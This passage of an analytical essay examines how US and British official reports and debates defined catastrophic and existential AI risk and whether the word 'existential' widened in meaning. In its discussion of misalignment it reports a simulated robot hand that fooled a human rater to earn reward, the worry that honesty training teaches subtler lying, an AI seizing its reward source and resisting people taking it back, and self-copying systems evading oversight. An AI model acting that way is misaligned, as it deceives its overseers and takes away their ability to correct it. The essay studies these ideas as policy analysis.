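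Congress did not name AI in these definitions, but its list of examples ends with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", which covers both misuse and misalignment. The explanatory report, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), is narrower. Its one sentence about AI concerns technology "being abused" in a way that poses catastrophic risk, and leaves out accidents. The senators may have picked the example that was easiest to explain.

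### How RAND applied the law to AI

Congress wanted the first assessment within a year. The Department of Homeland Security published it about ten months late, at the end of October 2024, going by the date in a commentary by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the Act's separate definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk, though its title combines the two terms.

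The department had commissioned the work from a research centre run by RAND, a nonprofit policy institute. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Willis and colleagues had trouble with even the Act's plain definition. Some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people are left. Others debate whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers, or lived on without free will under some manipulative power. To allow for these disagreements, Willis and colleagues considered well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. In their commentary, they also described existential risk as involving a permanent end of human potential, the half of Bostrom's definition that Congress had left out.

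The researchers used several measures of global catastrophe, including a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to a United Nations agency. They pointed out that cancer already kills about 10 million people a year, and heart disease and strokes more than 20 million, yet civilisation survives. Because a death toll can't distinguish a disaster that might end civilisation from deaths that occur every year without ending it, they also looked for new events that could lead to collapse.

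They identified two routes to catastrophe: malicious people use AI to pursue their goals, or AI influences critical systems "in ways that are misaligned with human goals". Most of the detail concerns misalignment. It includes the problem Russell had illustrated with King Midas, in which a system meets its stated goal but defeats the purpose. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing and earned the same reward. Similarly, developers can only punish the lies that somebody detects, so training a system to be honest may instead teach it to lie more skilfully.

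Willis and colleagues compared AI to gas poured on a fire because it has no physical force of its own but can make existing dangers worse. A faulty decision-support system could give a commander a false warning of enemy missiles, and the commander could then order a nuclear strike. The system may have failed only because its designers specified its task badly. Misalignment in this example could kill a vast number of people without a terrorist's involvement or an AI system seizing power. The pandemic example is about misuse. Scientists reversed the goal of a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity, then used it to design possible chemical weapons. The same approach might yield molecules with pandemic potential, though somebody would still have to make them in a laboratory.

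They discussed an AI takeover last and were sceptical of it. They found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years", and thought its likelihood over a century was unknowable. They asked what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and described existing answers as thought exercises. They also thought there was too little evidence to conclude that AI's effects on wars, pandemics and other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

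These judgements are less reassuring than they sound. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and rated the evidence about it as poor, which gives no grounds for confidence that the chance is low. They cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. Those answers concern the long run, so they don't contradict a 30-year forecast. In another survey, which does fall within that period, 80 participants gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. But many of them had a background in studying existential risk, so they weren't a representative group, and a survey records opinions without showing how the disaster would happen.

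Congress limited "existential" to extinction, which leaves out disasters that humanity would survive. The chapter by Willis and colleagues quotes a 1970 remark, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that once computers had control we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky "they might decide to keep us as pets". Most people would call that the end of humanity's prospects, but it is not an existential risk under the Act.

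Although the researchers were sceptical about an AI takeover, they still listed precautions: human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to reverse an AI system's changes, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They also proposed ways to recover from pandemics, such as developing medicines faster, but marked recovery as "not applicable" for AI because the routes to catastrophe were too uncertain to plan for the aftermath.

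### The Lords and the thousand-death catastrophe

A committee of the British House of Lords questioned 41 expert witnesses for an inquiry into large language models, which concentrated on the following three years. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, the chair asked Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, to describe the debate between "the limited nature of risk" and "the existential risk". The committee's February 2024 report put another category between the two.

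The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) uses a scale from the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of possible emergencies.

| Deaths | Level | Economic damage | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–17 |
| 9–40 | Limited | Tens of millions | 18–80 |
| 41–200 | Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 81–400 |
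| 201–1,000 | Significant | Billions | 400–2,000 |
| Over 1,000 | Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 2,000 |

The report puts the cost of the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which affected almost a third of England's health service trusts, at £92 million. That makes the attack "limited" on the report's scale of economic damage. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales over 18 years, according to the report, and a single attack that killed that many would be "moderate".

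A "catastrophic" event on this scale is a mass-casualty event, and the committee's summary specifies "UK deaths". The lowest common threshold for a *global* catastrophe is 10 million deaths, which is 10,000 times higher than the threshold on the British scale. The committee had a good reason for the difference, since civil servants planning for emergencies have to consider hospital beds and power stations in one country. But the British and American reports use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes.

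The committee placed three kinds of danger in the catastrophic category:

- **Biological or chemical attack.** Language models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.
- **Destructive cyber tools.** Future models might become part of systems that improve and copy themselves, move around the internet with little supervision and use payment services.
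- **Failure of critical infrastructure.** A model connected to a water, gas or electricity network might suddenly malfunction, and engineers might struggle to repair something whose workings they can't inspect.

The first danger is plainly misuse and the third is an accident. The second is harder to classify because the committee introduced it as malicious activity, but a system that copies and improves itself might also escape the control of the person who launched it. Three months later, ministers in Seoul listed self-copying among the ways AI might evade human oversight.

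The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave existential risk its own heading and based it on loss of control. In its baseline scenario, people gradually build extremely intelligent AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage, and then lose control of it. This could happen because they hand over more and more decisions to machines they don't understand, or because the AI pursues goals "not aligned with human welfare". The committee gave this second possibility, misalignment, a definite role in the worst outcome, but said much less about it when discussing disasters that might happen sooner.

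This arrangement is flawed because the committee defined a catastrophe by its size but described existential risk mainly by its cause. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would share a category with an explosion that killed 1,001, while an AI takeover would fall in a separate one. The committee also used a loose scale for existential risk. In its summary, it called existential risk "a global threat to human life" and, for comparison, gave estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion in a biological extinction event. The nuclear war would leave billions of survivors, so it would not meet the threshold of extinction that Congress had set. The biological event resembles a danger that the committee had already classified as catastrophic.

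Its forecasts and recommendations for the two categories were very different.

| | Catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within three years | Not likely, but "cannot be ruled out" | "Almost certain" not to happen |
| Within ten years | No separate forecast | "Highly likely" not to happen |
| Recommended action | Identify warning signs at once, require safety tests for the riskiest models, encourage safer design | Keep watch, without being distracted from nearer risks and commercial opportunities |

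The evidence for the existential forecast was mixed. Blunsom, whose company sells language models, did not see a strong existential risk from them. Russell told the committee, as he had told the Senate, that such models were only one piece of the puzzle. They lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a system would need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to develop that ability. Some surveys of people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. This testimony reasonably supports the three-year forecast. It supports the ten-year one less well, because Russell did not say that the missing ability would take more than ten years to develop.

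The wording of the forecast adds to the uncertainty. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee meant the phrase in that sense, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, which would be hard to reconcile with its advice that ministers not be distracted by the risk. It probably meant a much lower chance, since it also called the chance "remote", which means no more than about 5% on the same scale.

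Even a tiny chance can matter if the harm is large enough. If an event had a one in 10,000 chance of killing 2 billion people, the expected toll would be 200,000 deaths, or 200 times the committee's minimum for a catastrophe. These figures are only an illustration, and the catastrophes the committee had in mind could also be much larger than that minimum. But in its summary, the committee called existential concerns "exaggerated" mainly on the grounds that they were unlikely and distant, and setting priorities also requires considering how much would be lost.

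The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed several measures that would help with both kinds of risk. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that nobody had agreed on warning signs for an AI catastrophe as experts had for pandemics. John McDermid, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems, compared AI with aviation, where designers plan for faults. Investigators found the bug behind a 2014 failure in British air traffic control within 45 minutes, but McDermid did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model in that way. Russell complained that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them instead of building safe systems from the start.

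The committee acted on Russell's advice. It asked the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, to publish the engineering pathways that could lead to catastrophe and to look for ways to encourage developers to design for safety. Those measures might prevent a biological attack, and could also reveal a model escaping its operators' control. But the committee put his advice under catastrophic risk, so it recommended part of the remedy for misalignment while playing down the danger that concerned him most.

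The committee's report also used the language of control for a third problem, the "uncontrollable proliferation" of models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind told the committee that the spread of such a model is irreversible once a developer has released it. This differs from Bostrom's kind of irreversibility because humanity can still recover from most of what people do with the copies, even though nobody can recall them.

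### Seven paragraphs out of 259

The full House debated the report on 21 November 2024, nine months after its publication. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, opened with the benefits of AI and then asked for better early warning of "more catastrophic risks such as biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons or critical infrastructure failure". She also warned against letting fear dominate the conversation and thought the greatest danger was failing to seize the technology's opportunities, according to the record of the debate, the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She wanted safety tests only for the largest and riskiest models.

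Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, praised the report but objected that only seven of its 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk. According to the House of Lords record, he was deeply worried by the "breakneck pace" at which companies were developing AI with hardly any regulation.

Seven paragraphs is less than 3% of the report, but a paragraph count is a crude measure of how seriously the committee took the question. The inquiry was about language models over three years and also had to cover copyright, competition and the readiness of regulators. Even catastrophic risk, which the committee called an urgent blind spot, received only 13 paragraphs. Strasburger's objection is stronger against the conclusion. The committee used those seven paragraphs to advise the government that the subject deserved little attention, and that advice needed a fuller defence if there was any real chance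 of billions of deaths.

Lord Knight, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed that catastrophic events were not imminent but wanted a regulatory response to them. He next said that AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity" and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones. He compared the safeguards he wanted to those in medicine and defence.

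Replying to Knight and Strasburger the same afternoon, Lord Kamall, a member of the committee, recalled that witnesses had described "catastrophic risks". According to the House of Lords record, he defined these as about 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. His definition matched the committee's scale, but Knight had warned about extinction, which the committee had treated in writing as a separate category.

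In January 2026, in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI*, one peer cited Amodei's fear that individuals might use powerful AI to make biological weapons that could kill millions or, in the worst case, destroy all life on earth. That worst case is an existential risk in the strict sense, and it results from misuse. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei had used "existential" only for machines that people could not control. The peer then quoted the AI Security Institute, as the testing body was by then called, on dangers that arise when models themselves behave in ways nobody intended.

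### Where other official reports put misalignment

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016, was the first major American report on AI. It describes a "dystopian vision" in which machines design ever more intelligent machines until nobody can understand or control them. Humans would have lost control of their destiny at best and be "extinct at worst". This is close to Bostrom's definition, which also includes disasters that people survive. But the report concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research.

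Amodei made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023, when he suggested working on nearer risks as practice. This advice is sensible when the same policies address both nearer risks and those from very capable systems. But a government that follows it has no reason to adopt a measure in time if that measure would help only against very capable systems.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it. The commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commissioners focused on competition with China and on what hostile states and criminals might do with AI, including cyberattacks, disinformation and engineered pathogens. They also recommended a clear statement that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They treated misalignment mostly as a matter of reliability, saying that commanders need justified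 confidence that a system will work as intended. The examples Schmidt gave in London two years later, new biology and software attacks, were threats of the same kind.

British officials gave misalignment a more prominent place. In August 2023 the House of Commons science committee published an interim report on governing AI that listed twelve challenges, including bias, privacy and copyright, with the "existential challenge" last. The committee explained that because some people think AI is "a major threat to human life", governance should protect national security. This explanation mixes danger to humanity with danger to the state, much as Hillary Clinton's phrase "existential security threat" had.

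In January 2023, one of the committee's witnesses, the Oxford researcher Michael Cohen, had described the risk far more exactly. He told members that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and compared an AI system trained to seek rewards to a dog trained with treats. The dog learns to do what earns a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself and ignore its owner. The AI system might likewise take control of the source of its rewards, and then have reason to stop people from taking it back. The committee's one-line summary includes hardly any of this step-by-step account of misalignment.

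The government's discussion paper on frontier AI, published on the day of Sunak's speech in October 2023, divided the dangers into harm to society, misuse and loss of control. The paper acknowledged that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, but reported the concern of others that it could be "permanent and catastrophic". The word "permanent" supplies the condition that most speeches left out. In an accompanying paper, the government's science office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that were misaligned or poorly controlled. It added that such a system would first need to gain influence over something important, such as weapons or financial networks.

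The Lords drew on the government's discussion paper four months later for their own existential scenario. Officials had said that nobody could rule out the danger, but the peers called concern about it exaggerated. Both statements can be true of a risk that is small but real, though the first gives a minister a reason to seek more research and the second suggests focusing on other matters.

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, released a report that the State Department had commissioned. The consultancy warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The two main dangers it named were weaponisation, in which people use AI for attacks such as biological or cyber warfare, and loss of control, in which a highly capable system escapes human direction because its goals are misaligned. The State Department did not adopt these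 conclusions.

A month earlier the Lords had called misuse of AI a catastrophic risk and loss of control over it an existential one. Gladstone's grouping of the two avoids assuming that people would always survive misuse. But it also applies a phrase that fits a takeover by superhuman machines to a cyberattack on a power grid, which can make the attack sound like a threat to human survival. Each danger needs its own argument for how it could kill everyone, and that argument is harder to make for most weapons, since some people usually survive. Gladstone had a practical reason for treating the two together, because it wanted legal limits on the computing power used to train AI, which would restrict both a terrorist's future tools and uncontrollable machines.

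In September 2024, the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which grouped risks by who or what might suffer, such as individuals, societies, economies and the environment. It listed unintended actions by autonomous systems as one concern among many. This grouping suits an organisation whose member states face very different problems, and it keeps attention on the people most exposed to harm. But misalignment could appear under every heading, as a wrongly refused loan, a market crash or human extinction, without anyone being asked to deal with the common cause.

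## How far did the meaning widen, and why?

By 2023 a few prominent speakers were using "existential" for far smaller harms than Bostrom had in mind, but nobody has shown that speakers in general were doing so. Congress and Senator Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, reserved the word for human extinction. There is good evidence that the range of meanings grew, but much less that the typical meaning became milder.

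### Ten uses compared

The table applies ten uses of "existential" to the same five imaginary events as before: the attack that kills 5,000 people, the pandemic from which the world recovers, the collapse with recovery uncertain, the permanent dictatorship, and human extinction. The referent is the thing whose existence is in danger. The table leaves out Altman's 2015 blog post and the 2023 extinction statement because neither uses the word "existential". The last column ignores what caused each event, since each could have several causes.

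| Use | Least harm | Must it be permanent? | Cause | Referent | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2013 | Loss of most of humanity's potential | Yes | Any | Intelligent life from Earth | Collapse, if recovery never comes; dictatorship; extinction |
| Musk, 2017 | Harm to society as a whole | Not stated | Several | Human civilisation | Collapse; extinction; pandemic and dictatorship unclear |
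| US law, "existential risk", 2022 | Extinction | Yes, by its nature | Any | Humanity | Extinction |
| US law, "global catastrophic and existential threats", 2022 | Failure of critical infrastructure | No | Any | Infrastructure or civilisation | Attack, if it disables infrastructure; pandemic; collapse; extinction; dictatorship unclear |
| Schmidt, May 2023 | Many people harmed or killed | No | Misuse | People, in no fixed number | Attack; pandemic; collapse; extinction; dictatorship, if oppression counts as harm |
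| Amodei, July 2023 | A threat to humanity as a whole | Not stated | Loss of control | Humanity | Collapse; extinction; probably dictatorship |
| Blumenthal, July 2023 | Extinction | Yes, by its nature | Malice or mistake | Humanity | Extinction |
| Harris on weapons, November 2023 | Danger to millions of lives | No | Misuse | Humanity | Pandemic; collapse; extinction |
| Harris on people and democracy, November 2023 | A loss that feels existential to one person | No | Faulty systems and misuse | A person, a family or democracy | All five |
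| House of Lords committee, February 2024 | Billions of deaths, judging by its comparisons | Not stated | Loss of control | Human life worldwide | Collapse; extinction; dictatorship unclear |

Four of the ten uses cover the pandemic, even though humanity recovers from it. Two of those four also cover the attack, and another would if the attackers disabled critical infrastructure.

Defining existential risk by a number of deaths adds cases to Bostrom's definition and may also remove some. Suppose the dictatorship kills 1,000 people and the attack kills more. Any death threshold low enough to include the dictatorship also includes the attack, and a higher one may include only the attack. Schmidt left some room for the dictatorship by mentioning people "harmed" as well as killed, but his examples were all attacks, and few listeners would have thought of a dictatorship that killed no one.

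American law and Blumenthal limited "existential risk" to extinction, while Harris's remarks on weapons lowered the threshold to millions of deaths. All three left out permanent ruin that people survive, such as a lasting dictatorship.

Some of the entries depend on what the speaker meant by "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that people use the word for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. Harris may have meant that an engineered virus could be a cause of existential catastrophe, if there were some chance of a far worse outbreak. The table records the harm she described, so it may make her use of the term seem looser than it was.

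### What a few quotations can't prove

The comparison with earlier years is weak. Of the best-known warnings from 2014 to 2017, only three used "existential", two by Musk and one by Clinton, and none clearly referred to a disaster that humanity would survive. These three were not a random sample, and even a random sample of three would be too small. If a third of all public uses in those years had this wider meaning, the probability that a random sample of three would include none of them is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%.

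A change in who is speaking can also look like a change in meaning. Suppose researchers use the phrase in the wide sense 10% of the time and politicians 40% of the time. If politicians' share of all uses rises from 20% to 70%, the overall share of wide uses goes from

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%.

The share nearly doubles even though nobody has changed how they talk. These figures are invented, but something similar probably happened, because many more politicians were discussing AI in 2023 than in 2015. No speaker in the table is on record using the phrase strictly one year and loosely the next.

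Other researchers who work from a few selected texts have the same difficulty. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos, one each from people worried about existential risk, people who want AI to advance faster, and critics of AI's present harms. They called the result a snapshot. Their method suits a close reading of each group's assumptions but can't show how common those assumptions are.

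No published study appears to have tracked the meaning of "existential risk" through hearings, parliamentary debates or the news, though several have measured something similar. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes large-scale research on AI discourse as still "relatively small".

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They used software to label what each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. The share describing a very broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

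The software also distinguished sentences that name what is at risk from sentences that describe a danger but may leave out what it threatens. The share of the first kind grew by 39%, while the share of the second grew by 87%. This is the best available evidence that public talk about AI was becoming vaguer about what was at risk. The evidence is indirect because Ryazanov and colleagues didn't track the word "existential". They also left out newspapers behind paywalls, such as the *New York Times*, and much of the growth in talk of danger came from specific problems, such as fraud.

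*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers. Eleven focused mainly on long-term risk and 31 on short-term risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, and none of those was about long-term risk. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risk increased much more than articles on long-term risk. But the study defined "existential threats to humanity" as a long-term risk. If a politician had called a present-day fraud existential, the coders would have recorded a short-term risk, and the results would not show that the word had been used that way.

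*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the study of Congress closest to this question. It covers six hearings of Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted statements by theme and did not count phrases, but found that senators often repeated witnesses' claims about the benefits of AI without the qualifications. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't yet do so, and Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Senators may have simplified claims about danger in the same way, as Blumenthal did when he merged the witnesses' separate forecasts in July 2023.

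Parliamentary records would be a good place to look for a change in meaning. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a University of Helsinki study, uses British MPs' speeches from 2015 to 2022, but stops just before the speeches that matter most here. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses a much larger set of 1,514,950 speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Chueri and Törnberg had language models find the speeches about AI and work, and checked the models' coding. They coded what each speaker thought AI would do to work separately from what the speaker wanted done about it. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of all speeches were about AI and work, so a study of a rarer phrase would need an archive of similar size.

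A study that could settle the matter would collect every use of "existential risk" and "existential threat" near a mention of AI, from 2014 on, in hearings, parliamentary debates, company speeches and news. Readers who didn't know the date or the speaker would record the smallest harm the phrase could mean, whether that harm was permanent, what would cause it and what it threatened, or mark any of these "not stated". They would need to check one another's work, since the two readers in the ChatGPT study agreed just over 75% of the time on whether a sentence presented AI as harmful, neutral or helpful. They should also record the proposed policy separately, as Chueri and Törnberg did, or they might assume that anyone who wants controls on biological weapons is using the phrase loosely.

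About 200 uses from each period would be enough to give researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in wide uses from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to compare politicians with politicians and executives with executives to avoid the false trend in the example above. The mix of countries matters too, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the kinds of AI risk covered in the news differ from one country to another. The researchers should also collect uses of "existential" that have nothing to do with AI. If those widened at the same rate, the cause would be a general change in English rather than the debate about AI.

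### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual spread of harm-related words to more cases. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains it with the example of bullying. In the 1970s the word meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, directed at someone with less power. It then spread vertically, to milder behaviour such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of case such as adults at work and abuse online.

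Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has crept in both directions when people apply the word to AI. They compared recent writing on AI with the definition used in safety science, the engineering field that deals with accidents in aircraft, power stations and the like. In that field, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Some writers on AI now count damage to users' moods and emotional wellbeing as a safety problem, which is vertical creep. Others include social injustice or existential risk, which is horizontal creep. Existential risk was therefore one of the topics that widened the meaning of "safety", some time before Harris asked governments to widen it further.

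The same method works for "existential risk", with Bostrom's 2013 definition as the baseline. Against that baseline, Schmidt's definition and Harris's remarks on weapons are vertical creep, and her example of the man who loses his health plan is horizontal creep. Concept creep doesn't explain why Congress narrowed the term or why so many of the uses in the table omit permanent dictatorship. Haslam was also describing changes over decades, and two speeches in one year are weak evidence of gradual change.

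The amount of horizontal creep one finds depends heavily on the baseline. Fearnley and Habli chose theirs because many authors see AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards use the definition, and people in the field broadly agree on it. Bostrom's definition is a weaker baseline on all three counts. Musk probably knew it, but there is no sign that Schmidt or Harris was trying to follow it. Congress wrote only half of it into law, and researchers have argued about its boundaries for twenty years. The phrase would show much less horizontal creep, or none, if the baseline were the ordinary English meaning of "existential".

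Some of the apparent creep may also be a difference between groups. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they compare general safety with AI safety, as well as earlier uses with later ones. Comparing Oxford philosophers with a vice president has the same problem. It shows that philosophers and politicians use the phrase differently, but they may have done so ever since politicians first adopted it.

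### More causes or a lower bar?

A speaker can also add possible causes of an existential catastrophe without changing what counts as one. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to the same end. In a *decisive* existential risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an *accumulative* one, smaller AI-related harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

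Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust the authorities riot. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story could have done this. The everyday harms that Harris talked about lead to unrecoverable collapse, which meets Bostrom's definition.

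One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic. The hardest part of the case is the step from a terrible crisis to an irreversible one, and Kasirzadeh mostly assumes that step in the story. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small interacting harms. Kasirzadeh argues that their complexity is a reason to monitor them, and proposes computer simulations to test the idea.

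Harris asked whether each harm she described was existential for the person who suffered it. She did not argue that wrongful arrests, false news and faulty benefit systems could together bring down civilisation for good. That argument would have added causes of existential risk while keeping the strict outcome. In Kasirzadeh's account, a man's loss of his health plan is not an existential catastrophe, though millions of similar failures might contribute to one. Schmidt didn't describe an accumulation either. Neither speech is therefore an early version of the accumulative argument, although both might have been easier to defend if they had been.

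This distinction isn't always clear, because Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading in which small harms build up to a "catastrophic" risk instead of an existential one. A policymaker who adopted that reading but kept the word "existential" would be using it for a less severe outcome.

### Why some speakers used it more loosely

The simplest explanation is that Schmidt and Harris were speaking ordinary English. Damon Linker's *Our dangerous addiction to political hyperbole*, published in The Week in early 2019, said that an "existential threat" is literally a threat to the existence of something, whether a person, a country or the whole world. In Google's count of phrases in books, "existential threat" first appeared in the late 1950s, was rare until the 1980s, and then climbed steeply until 2008, when the data ended. The GDELT Project's *We're Talking More And More About 'Existential Threats'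 Since 2014* found that the phrase's use on American television news rose steadily from 2014, at first mostly in stories about the Islamic State.

By 2022, people were using "existential" very broadly. Candid Camera's *Roll Over Kierkegaard, It's All 'Existential'* (2022) listed an "existential crisis" for Bitcoin and giant sequoias at "existential risk" from wildfires. It also quoted Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, who had cited Musk at the 2016 Senate hearing. Nelson called climate change "the existential threat of our time". According to HSToday, American conservatives often used the phrase when complaining that social change threatened the national heritage.

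This history explains Harris's personal examples well. Once "existential" can apply to a tree or a currency, it can apply to a man and his health cover. It explains Schmidt much less well, because in ordinary English almost anything can face an existential threat, but its existence must still be in danger. Linker doubted that a disaster on the scale of the Black Death today, with well over a billion deaths, would deserve to be called an existential threat to the human race, since several billion people would survive. When the threat is to humanity, the plain meaning is close to the strict one. Most of the evidence concerns "existential threat", and the researchers' phrase, "existential risk", may have a different history.

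Linker blamed the looser uses on exaggeration, which he argued politicians, activists and columnists need to get attention on social media. That could explain why a speaker would call something survivable "existential", but it fits Schmidt less well, because he was explaining his term to a room of chief executives.

A related explanation comes from security studies, where "existential" has never required extinction. In their 1998 book *Security*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone presents it as an existential threat to something that must survive, and an audience accepts that it justifies emergency measures. The thing under threat, which they called the "referent object", may be a state, a nation's identity or a natural habitat, and what threatens its existence depends on what it is. Conquest, for example, can end a state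 while nearly all its people live.

Harris's example of democracy and Clinton's phrase "existential security threat" both fit this tradition well. Officials who work on defence would have heard the word in this sense for years, and so would Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and security. But his definition mentions only a large number of people, not a state or anything else that must survive. Harris's individual victims also fit less well, because the theory deals mainly with groups and institutions. She wanted ordinary rules on AI to cover more kinds of harm, and didn't ask for emergency powers.

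Some people suspect a political motive. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported a dispute over that related term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI systems give fair loans. He guessed that researchers on bias were broadening every term used for work against extinction in order to end that work. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's proposal for an AI bill of rights, replied that academics and company safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that the British government was the one changing its meaning, by narrowing it. She cited Harris's speech as American policy and noted that fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers concern both political parties.

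Speakers can win more allies by including more people's worries, and Harris won praise from Jacobs and Markey for her "inclusive" definition of AI safety. Yudkowsky's more hostile version of this explanation is a guess about his opponents' motives. He offered no documents to support it, and it concerns the word "safety", not "existential". The summit texts are evidence against coalition-building as a reason to widen "existential" in particular, because the governments at Bletchley Park built a broad coalition by leaving the word out. A speaker can also lose allies by calling more things existential. One person at a meeting of White House advisers told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to see a broader "AI safety" as "woke AI".

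The last explanation is that speakers wanted examples their audience could believe. Amodei acknowledged this pressure when he put biological weapons ahead of long-term risks that he thought were too abstract for senators. An official who has heard that AI poses an existential risk, and has to explain it in one sentence, may well choose a virus or a cyberattack as an example. Harris said that people "often" call her two examples existential, which suggests she thought she was repeating a common usage.

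The need to be believed can explain why speakers talked about weapons, but they could have called the weapons catastrophic instead of existential. Amodei and Clifford used the same near-term examples and kept "existential" for something worse. The wider use probably also required some carelessness by the speaker or by whoever summarised the speech, as in Akin Gump's note on Amodei's testimony.

Some speakers continued to explain the term strictly. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an American source describing the existential risks of AI as "the end of humanity". If a shortage of believable examples encouraged the looser uses, they should become rarer as uncontrolled AI becomes easier to imagine. By 2026 leaders did talk more about control, but most of them had stopped saying "existential", so their speeches are not evidence for or against this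 explanation. A speaker named Berger still used the word in July, when Fortune (2026) quoted him on companies racing to build superintelligence. Berger called this an existential threat to humanity, which fits the strict meaning, but also "a far more existential risk", which treats "existential" as a matter of degree.

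## Did government and company priorities move towards misuse?

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies introduced strict safeguards against misuse before safeguards against misalignment, though most companies had plans for both. Anthropic and OpenAI applied their first such safeguards to stop people making biological weapons. In 2025, Britain and the United States each removed "safety" from the name of their AI testing institute. Governments and companies continued to address loss of control, however. California and the European Union included it in their rules for AI developers in 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out an ability it associated with misaligned models.

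### What the companies promised

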